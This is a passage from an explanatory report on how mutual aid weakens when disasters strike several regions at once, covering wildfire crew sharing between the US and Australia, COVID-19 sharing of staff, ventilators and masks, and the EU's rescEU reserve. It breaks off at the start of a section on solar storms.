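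Even these figures probably understate the need. Bloem and colleagues note that fire managers tend to stop making requests when they know nobody can fill them. The figures cover requests within the American system, not requests to foreign partners, so they don't show that Australia failed to help. The number of fires also doesn't fully explain how many requests go unfilled. The centre left a larger share unfilled in 2023 than in 2025, although 2023 had fewer than half as many days at the two highest levels.

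Staffing may explain part of this. The Los Angeles Times cites a ProPublica report that the Forest Service lost 45 percent of its permanent employees in three years. The service said in 2024 that it had exceeded its hiring goal, but firefighters disputed its account of how many people it had, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *As Millions of Acres Burn*.

The US averaged 11 days a year at preparedness levels 4 and 5 in the 1990s, 45 in the 2000s, 27 in the 2010s and 58 from 2020 to 2025. The country now runs short of crews more often than it did in the 1990s, but the increase hasn't been steady.

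Australia sends few people compared with the size of an American shortage. The 138 who came in 2018 would have filled about seven American hand crews, which have about 20 members each, even if none of them had been managers. Australia depends far more on American aircraft. In 2020 a royal commission, an official inquiry, found that nearly all the large air tankers used in the Black Summer were contracted from overseas, and that more were hard to get at short notice. It recommended that Australia build up its own fleet.

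### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

In January 2025, the middle of the Australian summer, wind-driven fires destroyed about 16,000 buildings around Los Angeles. Australia publicly offered to help, but no Australians came. Cosmos says the US "reportedly declined" the offer. The Los Angeles Times reports more precisely that American officials never made a request. An Interior Department spokesperson said that the US first asks the countries with the least fire activity, and that severe fires had recently strained Australia's resources. One fire in Victoria had just taken 21 days to contain.

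Mexico and Canada sent help instead. Canada sent three crews, and the Government of British Columbia (2025) reports that it also sent 13 specialists to help manage the Palisades fire, one of the two largest fires.

Little can be concluded from Australia's absence. The US national preparedness level was only 2 during the fires, so the United States as a whole was not short of firefighters. More than 10,000 were already working around Los Angeles, and strong winds often hampered the aircraft. Kerley, who by then ran the air tanker company 10 Tanker, doubted that even 100 tankers would have made a difference. The episode mainly shows that officials took Australia off their list without having to ask for its help. When officials do this, the dispatch records don't show the unmet need.

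The fires did lead to some clear refusals of requests from South America. In a normal northern winter, most of 10 Tanker's large aircraft are in maintenance and one or two are available for requests from the Southern Hemisphere. That January, the company was fighting fires in California, and Kerley expected to turn down both Argentina and Ecuador.

Besides maintenance, agencies use the off-season for rest, training and controlled burning of dry fuel, and a longer fire season uses up those months. Robin Wills, a retired fire chief of the National Park Service, told the Los Angeles Times that many federal crews and aircraft are unstaffed in winter, and that fire staff have commonly worked 1,000 hours of overtime by September. An agency can therefore have no crews to lend even when it has no fires at home.

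### How an agreement can weaken unnoticed

The partnership still works. FFMVic, which fights fires on public land in Victoria, has had crews and managers working across the United States during a severe fire season there, and one of its senior officers has coordinated them from the national fire centre in Idaho. The deployment shows that Australia had people to spare that season, but it is weak evidence about whether Australia will have them in future years.

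A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how long it could take to notice the problem. The overlap is estimated at four weeks in 1979 and ten weeks now. Suppose each side needs all its own people on one in ten of its fire weather days, independently of the other. Both would then need everyone at the same time on about 0.3 days a year in 1979 and 0.7 days a year now. Because bad fire days tend to come in runs, this could mean a fortnight of simultaneous need once every 50 years at the 1979 rate and once every 20 years at the current rate.

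The risk would have grown two and a half times, but the agencies could not tell this from past deployments. The formal agreements are only about 25 years old, and such a fortnight could well not have happened in that time.

Fire agencies can see from weather records that the overlap between the two regions' fire seasons is growing, long before a disaster hits both at once. Australia has expanded its permanent firefighting fleet since the Black Summer, though Richardson and Ribeiro argue in Cosmos that both sides need to invest much more. Investing more means giving up some of the savings that made sharing attractive. Kerley wants American firefighters and aircraft to be available all year, and one of his first questions is what that would cost.

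## Staff, ventilators and masks during COVID-19

The overlap between the North American and Australian fire seasons grew over four decades, whereas COVID-19 put every American state into an emergency within weeks. On 13 March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. He later approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021, *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Any state asked for help through EMAC, the states' aid compact, now had an emergency of its own.

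However, hospitals in different regions filled at different times. China's worst weeks came in January and February, northern Italy's in March and New York's in early April. Regions could still help each other between these peaks if they were willing to guess how long the gaps would last.

### Why states kept their medical staff

Trina Sheets, who directs the association that administers EMAC, told CSG Midwest that states quickly learned to keep their medical resources close to home. They feared they would need those resources themselves, and lending people had also become more expensive. A health worker who went to another state had to quarantine for 14 days after returning.

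In Greer's example, emergency coordinators spend five days in a nearby state and then 14 in quarantine, so they must be paid for 19 days. He thinks the state that asked for them would be liable, since the quarantine results from the deployment. But he wants future agreements to settle this in advance, along with who pays for a hotel and whether people in quarantine may do some work. He also worries that a rich state could lend staff only on certain conditions, such as a mask mandate in the state that receives them.

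By Greer's figures, the host pays for 3.8 days for every day of work it gets. Longer deployments spread the cost of quarantine over more days. Quarantine doubles the cost of a two-week deployment, which is about the shortest that EMAC usually arranges, but adds only 15 percent to the cost of a 13-week one.

A state that lends staff may see its own epidemic grow quickly while they are away. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020), completed at the start of April, reported that confirmed American cases had been doubling in less than three days. Even at one doubling every three days, cases multiply about eightyfold in 19 days. Growth slowed once people stayed at home, but a state health director deciding in March could not count on that. A state with few patients and idle nurses therefore had a good reason to refuse, as utilities did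 before Sandy. The reason lasted much longer for states, because one that had escaped the virus in March could still face it in July.

### Nurses who travelled for pay

Many nurses crossed state lines through the ordinary labour market. American hospitals that are short of nurses hire "travel nurses" through staffing agencies, usually for 13 weeks. In *When Nurses Travel*, Gottlieb and Zenilman (2024) studied job postings and filled jobs from one of the country's twenty largest healthcare staffing firms. Openings for intensive-care nurses more than tripled in the early months of the pandemic, and the pay offered rose by half. In New York, openings for all nurses reached about 34 times their earlier level in the first week of April and were back to normal by 6 May.

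In a state with many cases, higher pay might attract nurses while the risk of infection deters them. To separate the two effects, Gottlieb and Zenilman compared nurses in COVID-related specialties with labour and delivery nurses. Births did not surge with the virus, so hospitals' need for delivery nurses stayed roughly constant. The researchers assumed that both groups wanted the same compensation for the risk. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in a state's pay drew 2 to 4 percent more travel nurses.

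That is a large response, but it consists of nurses choosing between states. Arizona cannot hire a nurse who takes a job in New York. The market therefore worked as outside aid while Arizona had nurses to spare.

In the spring of 2020, the average distance between a travel nurse's home and job rose from 800 to 1,200 kilometres. By the following winter, when cases were surging across the country, the firm was filling nearly as many jobs as at the spring peak, but the average distance had fallen below 900 kilometres. Nurses travelled much farther to reach states with more cases, except in the quarter of weeks when national cases were highest. In those weeks, if anything, they travelled slightly less far to reach such states.

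The figures come from one firm, and distance is only a rough measure of help, but they are some of the best evidence that outside aid weakens when regions need help at the same time, because they cover the same market in both a regional surge and a national one. Gottlieb told UChicago News that moving nurses between regions would probably not be enough in a national surge. The country would need more nursing in total, from longer hours, nurses who usually do less acute work, or trained nurses who had left the profession.

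Doctors and nurses could also help without travelling. EMAC already covered out-of-state medical licences, but nobody had considered using it for telehealth, medical care by telephone or video. During the pandemic, governors received a draft order that let professionals in good standing elsewhere treat patients in their state remotely, and several issued it. Telehealth requires no travel or quarantine, so a doctor in a quiet state can spend a free afternoon treating another state's patients and be back on the ward the next morning. It still takes up the doctor's time, which is scarce if every state is busy, and it can't replace hands-on care such as putting a patient on a ventilator.

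### California's ventilators

A ventilator, a machine that breathes for patients whose lungs are failing, is easier to lend than a nurse because it needs cleaning afterwards but no quarantine. On 6 April 2020 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced that the state would lend 500 of its own ventilators. He said he knew other states would do the same for California if its own hospitals were full (California governor's office, *California to Send 500 State-Owned Ventilators to the National Stockpile*, 2020).

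California lent 500 ventilators to other parts of the country. New York, New Jersey and Illinois got 100 each, and Maryland, Delaware, Nevada and the District of Columbia were to divide the other 200, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois receives 100 ventilators from California*. California had announced the loan as one to the national stockpile, but the machines went out under EMAC, according to the National Emergency Management Association's *California Shares Lifesaving Ventilators with Hard Hit States Through EMAC* (2020). The association adds that two other states had sent protective equipment and a team to help manage the public health response. California lent another 50 ventilators on 15 April, according to the Michigan governor's office's *Governor Gretchen Whitmer Thanks California Governor Gavin Newsom for Loaning 50 Ventilators* (2020).

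California lent 500 ventilators to the national stockpile before its own peak, which its forecasters expected in May (Ronayne, *California to loan 500 ventilators to national stockpile*, Associated Press). The loan confused some of the state's counties, according to Chen's *Controversy in California after governor sends 500 ventilators back to national stockpile* (2020). Governor Newsom said California would get the ventilators back if it needed them in a few weeks, Sharon Bernstein reported. A state that lends through EMAC has less assurance, because EMAC has a rule against early recall.

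Nevada returned 50 ventilators in May, according to KNPR (2020). Cases there had levelled off before hospitals reached the threshold for declaring a surge. It is unclear how many of the other 500 went back, or when. Washington State, which had an early outbreak, also returned more than 400 ventilators to the national stockpile so that states in crisis could use them.

These loans were generous but small. The 550 ventilators California lent were less than 1 percent of the roughly 70,000 in the country. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that New York might need 7,600 to 9,200 more at its peak if the epidemic was worse than average. California lent it 100, while the federal government had already allocated it 4,400 by the end of March. New York had also ordered 17,000 at about $25,000 each, but expected only 2,500 within two weeks. States were reportedly bidding against each other for new machines.

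### Could states have shared more?

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing of the peaks matters. Suppose ten states own 500 ventilators each, and each state needs 1,400 at its peak and 400 the rest of the time. If the peaks never coincide, the nine other states can lend 100 each, which covers the shortfall of 900. If two states peak together, the other eight can lend only 800 ventilators against a combined shortfall of 1,800.

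In April 2020 several research groups tried a similar calculation with real forecasts. Bertsimas, Boussioux and colleagues (2020), in *From predictions to prescriptions*, forecast hospital admissions in each state and assumed that a quarter of those patients would need a ventilator. They then used a computer model to calculate how many ventilators to move between which states each day, to minimize the shortage while limiting the number and distance of transfers.

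They found that the country had enough ventilators in total for its projected COVID-19 patients, but not in the right places. Transfers between states could have ended the shortages, even without the federal stockpile, and no state would have had to share more than 10 percent of its supply at any time. The largest transfers would have gone from Ohio, Pennsylvania and North Carolina to New York and New Jersey. Most transfers needed to happen early, so states would have had to lend ventilators based on a forecast.

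Mehrotra and colleagues made their states more cautious. Their model covers 70 days from 23 March and tests a range of forecasts instead of relying on one. It assumes that the federal government has 20,000 ventilators to distribute and that factories add 100 a day, rising to 300 from mid-April. The model limits what a state can lend on any day:

loan ≤ ventilators kept − (1 − τ) × starting ventilators − 1.5 × patients

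The starting ventilators are those the state can use for COVID-19 patients, the patients are those who need a ventilator that day, and τ is the share of its starting ventilators that the state is willing to lend. If the right-hand side is negative, the state lends nothing. For example, if a state has 1,000 ventilators and 200 patients and is willing to lend a quarter of its ventilators, the result is 1,000 − 750 − 300 = −50, so the state keeps all 1,000 even though 800 are idle.

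The results depend heavily on how many ventilators other patients are using, and sharing helps least when most are already in use in every state. If other patients need 60 percent of each state's ventilators, the country is about 300 short on the worst day of the most severe scenario. Sharing cuts that shortage to about six when states are willing to lend half of their remaining machines. If other patients need 75 percent, the same willingness to share cuts the worst day's shortage only from about 2,700 to 2,260, or 16 percent.

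*States Could Save Lives by Sharing Ventilators with Each Other*, an article from Chicago Booth, reports estimates by Dan Adelman, an operations researcher at the school. He assumed that no state would lend ventilators until its own cases had peaked. With average demand, he estimated that nearly 27,000 people would die for lack of a ventilator if the federal stockpile stayed in storage. Distributing the stockpile once would save about 9,000 of them, and moving those machines to other states as each state's peak passed would save about 5,000 more. If demand was at the top of the forecasts, sharing hospitals' own ventilators as well would save 14,000 more people than distributing the stockpile once, but this could take more than 18,000 separate moves.

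Staggered peaks make a ventilator more useful even if every state looks after itself first. Adelman's estimates of lives saved are much less certain, because he used forecasts whose accuracy others had questioned and, as Nevada found, not every expected surge arrived. The models of Bertsimas and Mehrotra also include ventilators but not the staff who run them, and a borrowed ventilator doesn't help a hospital that has no nurse to monitor it.

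Actual sharing fell far short of these plans. Bertsimas and colleagues described the transfers in April as isolated. On 14 April the president announced a programme for hospitals to share ventilators, but it launched with only 4,000 of the roughly 62,000 that hospitals owned.

A central stockpile also depends on staggered peaks, because a ventilator can be reused in a second region only if the first has finished with it in time. *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, a pre-COVID-19 study of Texas, estimated how closely peak demand in the state's eight health regions coincided. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, it favoured keeping more machines in the regions than in a central store.

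### Patients who crossed borders

European countries also moved patients to hospitals with room for them. According to *Coronavirus*, a European Commission web page on cooperation between member states, German hospitals took 130 patients from France, 44 from Italy, 46 from the Netherlands and 23 from the Belgian province of Liège. Austria treated 11 intensive-care patients from Italy and three from France, and Luxembourg took at least 11 from France.

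The four German figures add up to 243 people. That is a small number for a pandemic, but Italian doctors reported that critically ill patients often needed a ventilator for 15 to 20 days. If that was typical, the transfers to Germany freed intensive-care beds for a total of about 3,600 to 4,900 days in the hospitals the patients left.

Moving patients avoids several of the problems of moving staff or machines. The patient goes to a hospital where the bed, ventilator and trained team are already together, and the staff don't have to live away from home. The host region can also limit its commitment by reserving a fixed number of beds. German states reserved 85 for patients from Italy and 98 for patients from France. But each patient needs an ambulance, helicopter or plane with medical staff on board, and must be well enough to travel. The host also can't send a patient back halfway through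 treatment if its own hospitals fill up.

Some medical staff also crossed European borders. Poland sent 15 doctors and paramedics to Brescia in Lombardy, and Romania and Norway sent teams to Milan and Bergamo.

### Italy's request for masks

On 26 February 2020, Italy requested masks through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which passes a country's appeal to the other members, but none of them offered any.

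In early March 2020, France and Germany made it harder for Italy even to buy masks. France requisitioned protective equipment for its own health workers on 3 March, and Germany banned exports of it on 4 March. *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy* (Bown, 2022) reports that both measures applied to sales to other EU countries, including Italy. On 8 March, the day before Italy went into lockdown, the German government stopped a shipment of 240,000 masks on its way to Switzerland (Medical Xpress, 2020).

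France and Germany allowed masks and gowns through to Italy after the European Commission intervened. On 15 March the Commission introduced controls on exports from the EU, hoping that members would sell to each other again if they knew the goods would stay inside the union. Germany lifted its own export ban four days later.

Nine Chinese doctors and several tonnes of equipment landed in Italy on 12 March. China could send them partly because its own epidemic had started earlier and was already easing. German medical equipment, including ventilators, followed on the weekend of 21 March, and France eventually donated a million masks and 20,000 protective suits.

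A million masks is less than it sounds. At two a day each, it supplies 50,000 health workers for ten days.

### Why masks ran short everywhere

After a hurricane, demand for line crews jumps in one region, while other regions have as many crews as before. During COVID-19, demand for masks rose even in places that had no patients yet, because people there expected some.

The OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak* estimated that if a third of the world's 43 million health workers used two masks a day, they would need about 28 million daily. Carers and suspected patients might need another 12 million. China made around 20 million masks a day in January 2020, about half of the world's output, so even this modest use would have taken nearly everything the world's factories could make. China alone would have needed an estimated 240 million a day to supply its healthcare,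 manufacturing and transport workers.

The second difficulty was that a few countries made most of the masks. China made half of the world's output, and the EU's production was mainly in the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Poland. The factories also depended on a special filter fabric, melt-blown polypropylene, which few companies could make. In reliability engineering, a shared supplier is a coupling factor. Two distant countries that would never have the same hurricane can run out of masks together because they buy from the same factories.

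China, the largest producer of protective equipment, was also the first country with an outbreak. It began importing more of the equipment and exporting less. In the first quarter of 2020, its mask exports were 12.5 percent lower than a year earlier. Its exports of protective garments fell by 22 percent, and about three-quarters of that drop came from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. American imports from China also fell, and imports from other countries did not rise by a comparable amount. By early April, the US federal stockpile of protective equipment was almost empty.

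The OECD says that the Chinese government in effect bought all the masks ordered in January and February. Chinese officials denied restricting exports, and Bown points out that trade figures cannot show whether they did, because higher demand at home or factory closures during a lockdown would also have reduced exports.

Other governments then restricted exports openly. Taiwan was first, on 24 January. By 14 April the OECD listed 42 economies that had introduced bans, licences or requisitions covering masks, though two of those economies had already lifted them. The list counts the EU as one economy and also names four of its members separately, so counting each of the 27 members once brings the total to 64.

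Some of the countries that banned mask exports made hardly any masks themselves and wanted to stop traders from reselling imported ones abroad. Colombia, Ecuador, Malaysia and Ukraine banned exports while removing barriers to imports. That policy makes sense for one country, but it cannot work if every country adopts it, because every import has to be exported by another country.

It is hard to tell how much the restrictions reduced supply. Bown notes that EU exports did not surge when the EU's controls expired, which suggests that demand at home had been holding them down. But for a country like Switzerland, it mattered a great deal that a government could stop a shipment a buyer had already arranged. Unlike a refusal to lend a crew, which leaves a stricken region with what it had, a neighbour's export ban can cut off goods the region was relying on in ordinary trade.

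Money also bought fewer masks. In April 2020 China's export price for masks was about eight times its December level, and for masks going to the EU it was more than 13 times as high. A donation that would have paid for a million masks before the pandemic paid for about 74,000 at the April EU price. Cash is among the most useful kinds of outside aid after a local disaster because the recipient can buy supplies from places that have plenty, but in March and April 2020 few places had plenty of masks to sell.

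### New production

The concentration of mask production in China, which had caused the shortage, also helped relieve it. Chinese factories made 116 million masks a day by the end of February, almost six times their January output, and may have made 200 million a day by the end of March. Carmakers, an electronics company and a manufacturer of baby goods converted production lines to masks. The Chinese government also brought in 103 companies to expand production of the filter fabric, so that the new lines would not stand idle. France also tripled its mask output.

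The table gives Bown's figures for three of China's exports.

| Product | Volume, January–March 2020, compared with a year earlier | Volume, April–December 2020, compared with a year earlier | Price in April 2020, compared with December 2019 | Price in December 2020, compared with December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and respirators | −12.5% | +130% | +721% | +86% |
| Protective garments | −22% | +272% | +536% | +117% |
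| Hospital gloves | −3% | +68% | +25% | +270% |

By April, about three months after the outbreak began to spread, China's exports of most protective equipment had returned to their earlier level, and its mask exports were nearly twice their earlier level. But buyers were still paying almost twice the old price in December, so factories had eased the shortage without ending it.

Gloves became scarce later. Before the pandemic, the United States made about 500 million nitrile gloves a year. At one point during the pandemic it used 1.8 billion a week, so a year's domestic production would have lasted about two days. John Polowczyk, who led the federal task force on protective equipment, said that manufacturers could not close a gap like that by adding another shift.

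Ventilators took longer still to arrive. In mid-April the US government expected 6,190 new ones by 8 May, 29,510 by 1 June and 137,431 by the end of the year, according to a news summary by KFF Health News. The last figure is nearly twice the number the country had owned, and normal American production was about 30,000 a year. But New York needed the machines in April, and officials knew that cases might peak before most of them arrived.

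Some extra N-95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, came from other industries. More than 95 percent of those used in the United States had protected workers from dust and chemicals, and regulators approved them separately from medical ones. In March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration let hospitals use the industrial kind, which gave them a new source of masks without taking any from neighbouring regions.

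In early May, seven northeastern states agreed to look for suppliers jointly and combine their orders. By then shortages had started to ease, and the states turned to coordinating how they reopened. Joint buying could have stopped them from bidding up prices for each other, though it would not have produced more masks immediately.

### How much the timing helped

COVID-19 was a common-mode failure in that one virus threatened every region, but the first wave reached them at different times, which allowed some aid to continue. China could send doctors to Italy in March because it had already passed its peak, Germany could take French patients because it had spare intensive-care beds, and California could lend ventilators to New York because it expected its own surge later.

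If the virus had reached China's factories last, they could have supplied masks to everyone else at first. The mask shortage would probably have been much worse if the virus had closed those factories in April, when Europe and New York were desperate. Outbreaks also became less staggered over time. By the winter of 2020–21, many American states had surges at the same time, and travel nurses stopped going farther to reach the worst-hit ones.

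New production could replace outside aid only for goods that factories can make quickly. Mask output grew tenfold in about two months because other manufacturers could convert their production lines. Training an intensive-care nurse takes longer than that, so hospitals had to get more hours from people who already had the skills.

Stocks can meet demand until new production is available. Adelman thought the federal ventilator stockpile should have been at least four times as large for COVID-19, and Sheets concluded that each state needed an adequate stock of its own. The United States has since spent more than $1 billion on subsidies to expand domestic production of protective equipment, and the EU created a common medical stockpile in March 2020. The OECD considers it far too expensive for every country to build enough factories for a crisis. It prefers a combination of stocks, advance agreements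 with companies that can convert their production lines, and open trade.

A stock of masks would need to last only until factories caught up with demand, not for the whole pandemic. If that took 90 days, a country with 100,000 health workers each using two masks a day would need 18 million masks. It would need more if prices stayed as high as they did in 2020, or if the public wanted masks too.

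## The European Union's common emergency reserve

The EU created its common emergency reserve, rescEU, in 2019, after voluntary aid fell short during the fires of 2017. The reserve consisted of firefighting aircraft when Italy requested masks in February 2020 and nobody answered. In both cases, the countries that would normally have helped were facing the same emergency or expecting it. The EU has since spent billions of euros on equipment that should be available even when member states can't help each other.

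### From voluntary offers to a reserve

The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism dates from 2001, and ten countries outside the EU now take part, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. A country that needs help applies to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, which forwards the request to a contact point in each participating country. Those countries offer what they can spare, and the country that asked accepts or declines each offer. In 2013 the EU added a pool of teams and equipment that members register in advance, so the centre knows what exists before a disaster, though members can still refuse to send them.

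In 2017 fires burned large areas of Europe and killed more than 100 people in Portugal. That October, fires burned on both sides of Portugal's northern border, so Spain, the nearest source of help, had its own fires to fight. The EU created rescEU through Decision 2019/420 because, according to the decision's preamble, voluntary offers do not always bring enough help, particularly when disasters hit several member states at once.

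The reserve is a last resort, used when national crews, neighbours' offers and the pool are not enough. A country that hosts part of it must then send it, according to the main independent assessment, the European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism’s rescEU reserve* (2026). States in EMAC, by contrast, can withhold help. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides between conflicting requests for the reserve, so a host doesn't have to judge whether another country's fire is worse than its own. Hosts can use the equipment at home when the mechanism doesn't need it.

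### The medical stockpile

On 19 March 2020, three weeks after Italy's request, the Commission added a stockpile of medical equipment, including ventilators and masks, to the reserve. The initial budget was €50 million. Member states that volunteered to host the stockpile bought the equipment, and the EU paid 90 percent of the cost while they paid the rest, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19* (2020). The first masks reached Italy on 25 April, two months after its request.

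Buyers who start building a stockpile in the middle of a shortage compete for the same masks as the hospitals they will supply. They can send the masks where the need is greatest, but they can't add many to the total supply.

*Regulation (EU) 2021/836* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2021) allows the Commission to buy or rent supplies itself in urgent cases when member states cannot provide them immediately. This power covers equipment and supporting services, but not response teams or experts. The EU also took over the full cost of developing the reserve.

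During the pandemic, a lack of transport made it hard for members to send or receive help, so the regulation also added transport to the reserve. Only two countries answered a 2022 call to provide aircraft for cargo, passengers and patients, and one of them withdrew. The other country's budget for the planes grew from €27 million to almost €136 million, partly because its first proposal left out the cost of flying hours. A key step in hiring the planes came 27 months late, and the auditors found that the planes on offer could not easily carry some equipment, such as forest firefighting vehicles.

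### What the reserve holds

The reserve had 22 firefighting planes and five helicopters in 12 countries for the summer of 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU deploys largest ever wildfire response for 2026 summer* (2026). Twenty-three countries hosted part of the reserve at the end of 2025. The reserve also includes field hospitals, medicines, generators and protective equipment for chemical and nuclear accidents. One project supplies container towns, each with housing, sanitation and basic medical services for 256 people.

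The new firefighting planes that the EU has ordered have not arrived, so for now it pays countries to keep other planes on call during the fire season, from 15 June to 31 October. The auditors examined one such deal, which budgeted €4.8 million for two Italian planes and their crews. A project to buy two new planes has a budget of €100 million. Standby is much cheaper, but if the planes were already in a national fleet, it doesn't add to Europe's total and only gives other countries a firmer promise that they can use them.

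The EU is buying 12 new planes for Portugal, Spain, France, Italy, Croatia and Greece. No current supplier had a suitable model, so the six countries approached a manufacturer outside the EU that had stopped making one. Restarting production required an order of at least 20 planes, and the negotiations took over two years. A Commission spokesperson once expected the planes in 2026 and 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU organises more firefighters to fight wildfires this summer, aircraft still insufficient*. According to a more recent forecast on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the first will arrive by 2028. Under one contract the auditors examined, delivery is scheduled for 2029 and 2030, more than a decade after the fires that prompted the reserve.

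The EU allocated €2.9 billion to rescEU for 2021–2027, which is less than €1 a year for each of its roughly 450 million residents. About 70 percent of this came from a temporary COVID-19 recovery fund.

### Fires in several countries at once

The reserve can work well when one country is in trouble. In September 2024, fires in Portugal burned about 124,000 hectares in a week. Portugal asked for help the day after they broke out, and the mechanism sent eight firefighting planes from France, Spain and Italy, six of them from rescEU. Portugal had up to 38 aircraft and more than 6,000 people at work, so the planes from abroad were only a small part of the effort.

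In August 2025, Greece, Spain, Bulgaria, Montenegro and Albania asked for help within a week. It was Spain's first request for help with forest fires. The Commission assigned Spain two rescEU planes from France and planned to move two Swedish planes from Bulgaria to Greece, according to the European Commission's *EU Civil Protection Mechanism responds multiple wildfires across continent* (2025). The reserve could help several countries partly because planes could move from one fire to another.

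The following summer was a harder test. By the end of July 2026, fires had burned two and a half times the usual area for that point in the season, according to Politis' *EU Deploys Firefighting Forces to Belgium and Spain* (2026). Portugal and France had both asked for help over one weekend early that month, according to the European Commission's *EU deploys wildfire support to face multiple fires across Portugal and France* (2026). By 27 July France had received seven planes and four helicopters from rescEU, while Spain had six water-bombing planes from Greece, Italy and Türkiye, according to Agence Europe. Those three countries had fires of their own that month, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Fighting the wildfires as one* (2026). They lent planes despite some of the same pressure faced by the utilities that kept their crews at home before Sandy.

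The June fleet had only four helicopters outside France, so France had probably borrowed all of them. In late August, four rescEU helicopters from Czechia, Romania and Slovakia, presumably the same ones, went to Serbia, according to the European Commission's *EU sends urgent support to Serbia as wildfires intensify* (2026). If Serbia had needed them in July, officials would have had to choose between Serbia and France.

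The auditors' figures cover an earlier period, 2022 to 2024, when countries made 225 requests to the mechanism and it turned down 18. Thirteen of those came from countries outside the mechanism, which can use the reserve only if their disaster significantly affects members or their citizens. Four came from EU members. Some requests failed because planes were already in use elsewhere, or because the reserve did not yet stock the requested item, such as mpox vaccine. The auditors considered the reasons justified, and they probably were.

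The auditors also checked six fire deployments in detail, and all of them met the deadlines of three hours for a rapid response and 24 hours otherwise. This is strong evidence that the reserve moves quickly when it has something to send, but weaker evidence that it is large enough, because a request counts as answered even if the country gets less than it needs.

### Paying for upkeep

A reserve also has to stay usable between emergencies. Medicines expire, batteries need charging and instruments need checking. For one stockpile of medical, chemical and nuclear supplies, the host estimated that storage alone would cost €10 million, while full maintenance, including replacing expired goods, would cost up to €68 million.

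The temporary COVID-19 money was due to run out in 2026, and the projects it funded had planned maintenance only until September 2026 at the latest. Most of the projects in the auditors' sample were not fully stocked until the beginning of that year. The Commission later allowed projects to continue until the end of 2028, but in March 2026 it still hadn't decided who would pay for maintenance before the next long-term budget begins in 2028.

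The deadline also affected what countries bought. In 2022, applicants for chemical and nuclear stockpiles asked for much less money than the Commission had available. The Commission cited the war in Ukraine and suggested that they ask for more, and one more than doubled its budget. The war may well have justified the extra equipment, but the auditors concluded that the call was also a way to use up the recovery money in time. Some members had classified their existing stocks as secret, so the Commission couldn't tell exactly what was missing.

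The worst case involved generators for Ukraine. The EU's anti-fraud office recommended recovering more than €91 million of a €114 million grant because of overpricing and a lack of competition. The generators still in warehouses are unavailable while national investigations continue.

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a new law that would combine civil protection with preparation for health emergencies, with a budget of €10.7 billion for 2028–2034. The comparable current budget, which includes existing health spending, is €5.3 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors sceptical about Civil Protection Mechanism*. The proposal would therefore about double the budget, though it is almost three times the €3.7 billion that excludes health spending. The European Court of Auditors wanted a clearer boundary between the two kinds of spending, according to EU Reporter's *EU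 auditors urge clearer separation of health spending* (2026). The European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of local and regional governments, warns in its opinion *Union Civil Protection Mechanism* (2026) that even €10.7 billion might not be enough.

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted 424 to 105 to ask for €12.42 billion, with 40 percent for civil protection, 40 percent for health and the rest flexible, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed part of its own position on 20 November, according to the Council of the EU's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). The two institutions must still agree on a final text.

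### What a reserve can and cannot replace

Planners have to guess what a reserve will need to hold. rescEU started with aircraft, but a year later Europe needed masks. When Russia attacked Ukraine's power supply, the voluntary pool had no category for generators, and members' spontaneous offers fell far short of the need. The EU then added generators to rescEU and delivered them, so a reserve can adapt if someone can still make the goods. Adapting is much harder for equipment that takes a long time to make, such as large grid transformers, which a region needs to stock beforehand.

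Skilled people are harder to hold in reserve than goods. The rescEU reserve includes aircrews and medical staff, but they work for the countries that host them, and the Commission can't buy more in an emergency. Fourteen countries placed 777 firefighters in high-risk parts of southern Europe for the summer of 2026, before the fires began. This avoids the delay New York suffered before Sandy, but their home countries have to do without them while they are away. Parliament wants the new law to support medical teams that work across borders and transfers of patients between countries. These measures would share existing staff rather than add more.

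A common reserve could also lead members to spend less on their own preparations. To prevent this, the law makes each country responsible for handling the disasters it can reasonably expect. But in one of the six fire deployments the auditors checked, the country was overwhelmed because it lacked firefighting planes. This one case doesn't show that the reserve caused the shortage, and a small country may sensibly prefer to share planes it would seldom use.

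EU law requires the reserve to have an appropriate geographical spread, but the auditors found that the spread depended on which countries volunteered to host. Of the 22 planes in the 2026 fleet, 20 were in southern Europe and two in Sweden. Planes in the south can reach most large fires quickly, but their hosts are likely to need them at the same time, since neighbours such as Portugal and Spain often have extreme fire weather together. The Swedish planes take longer to arrive, but Sweden is less likely to need them during a Mediterranean heatwave.

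If every member asks at once, the Commission has to ration. Portugal got eight aircraft in September 2024, and at that rate the 2026 fleet of 27 would be enough for three countries. The same aircraft can help more countries over a summer if the fires come at different times. Masks are used up, so a stockpile has to be large enough for everyone even if the outbreaks are months apart.

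## A severe solar storm and the electricity grid

A severe solar storm could damage large transformers, the machines that raise and lower voltage on the electricity grid, in several countries on the same night. It could also shut down the grid but leave most of the equipment intact, in which case engineers can restore power in hours or days, and sooner if a neighbouring grid is still running. If many transformers burn out, some places could wait years for new ones, and visiting line crews could do little to shorten the wait. Replacements are hard to supply from a common reserve because a transformer built for one site often won't fit another. Researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely, so they also disagree about how much outside aid would help.

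### From the Sun to a transformer

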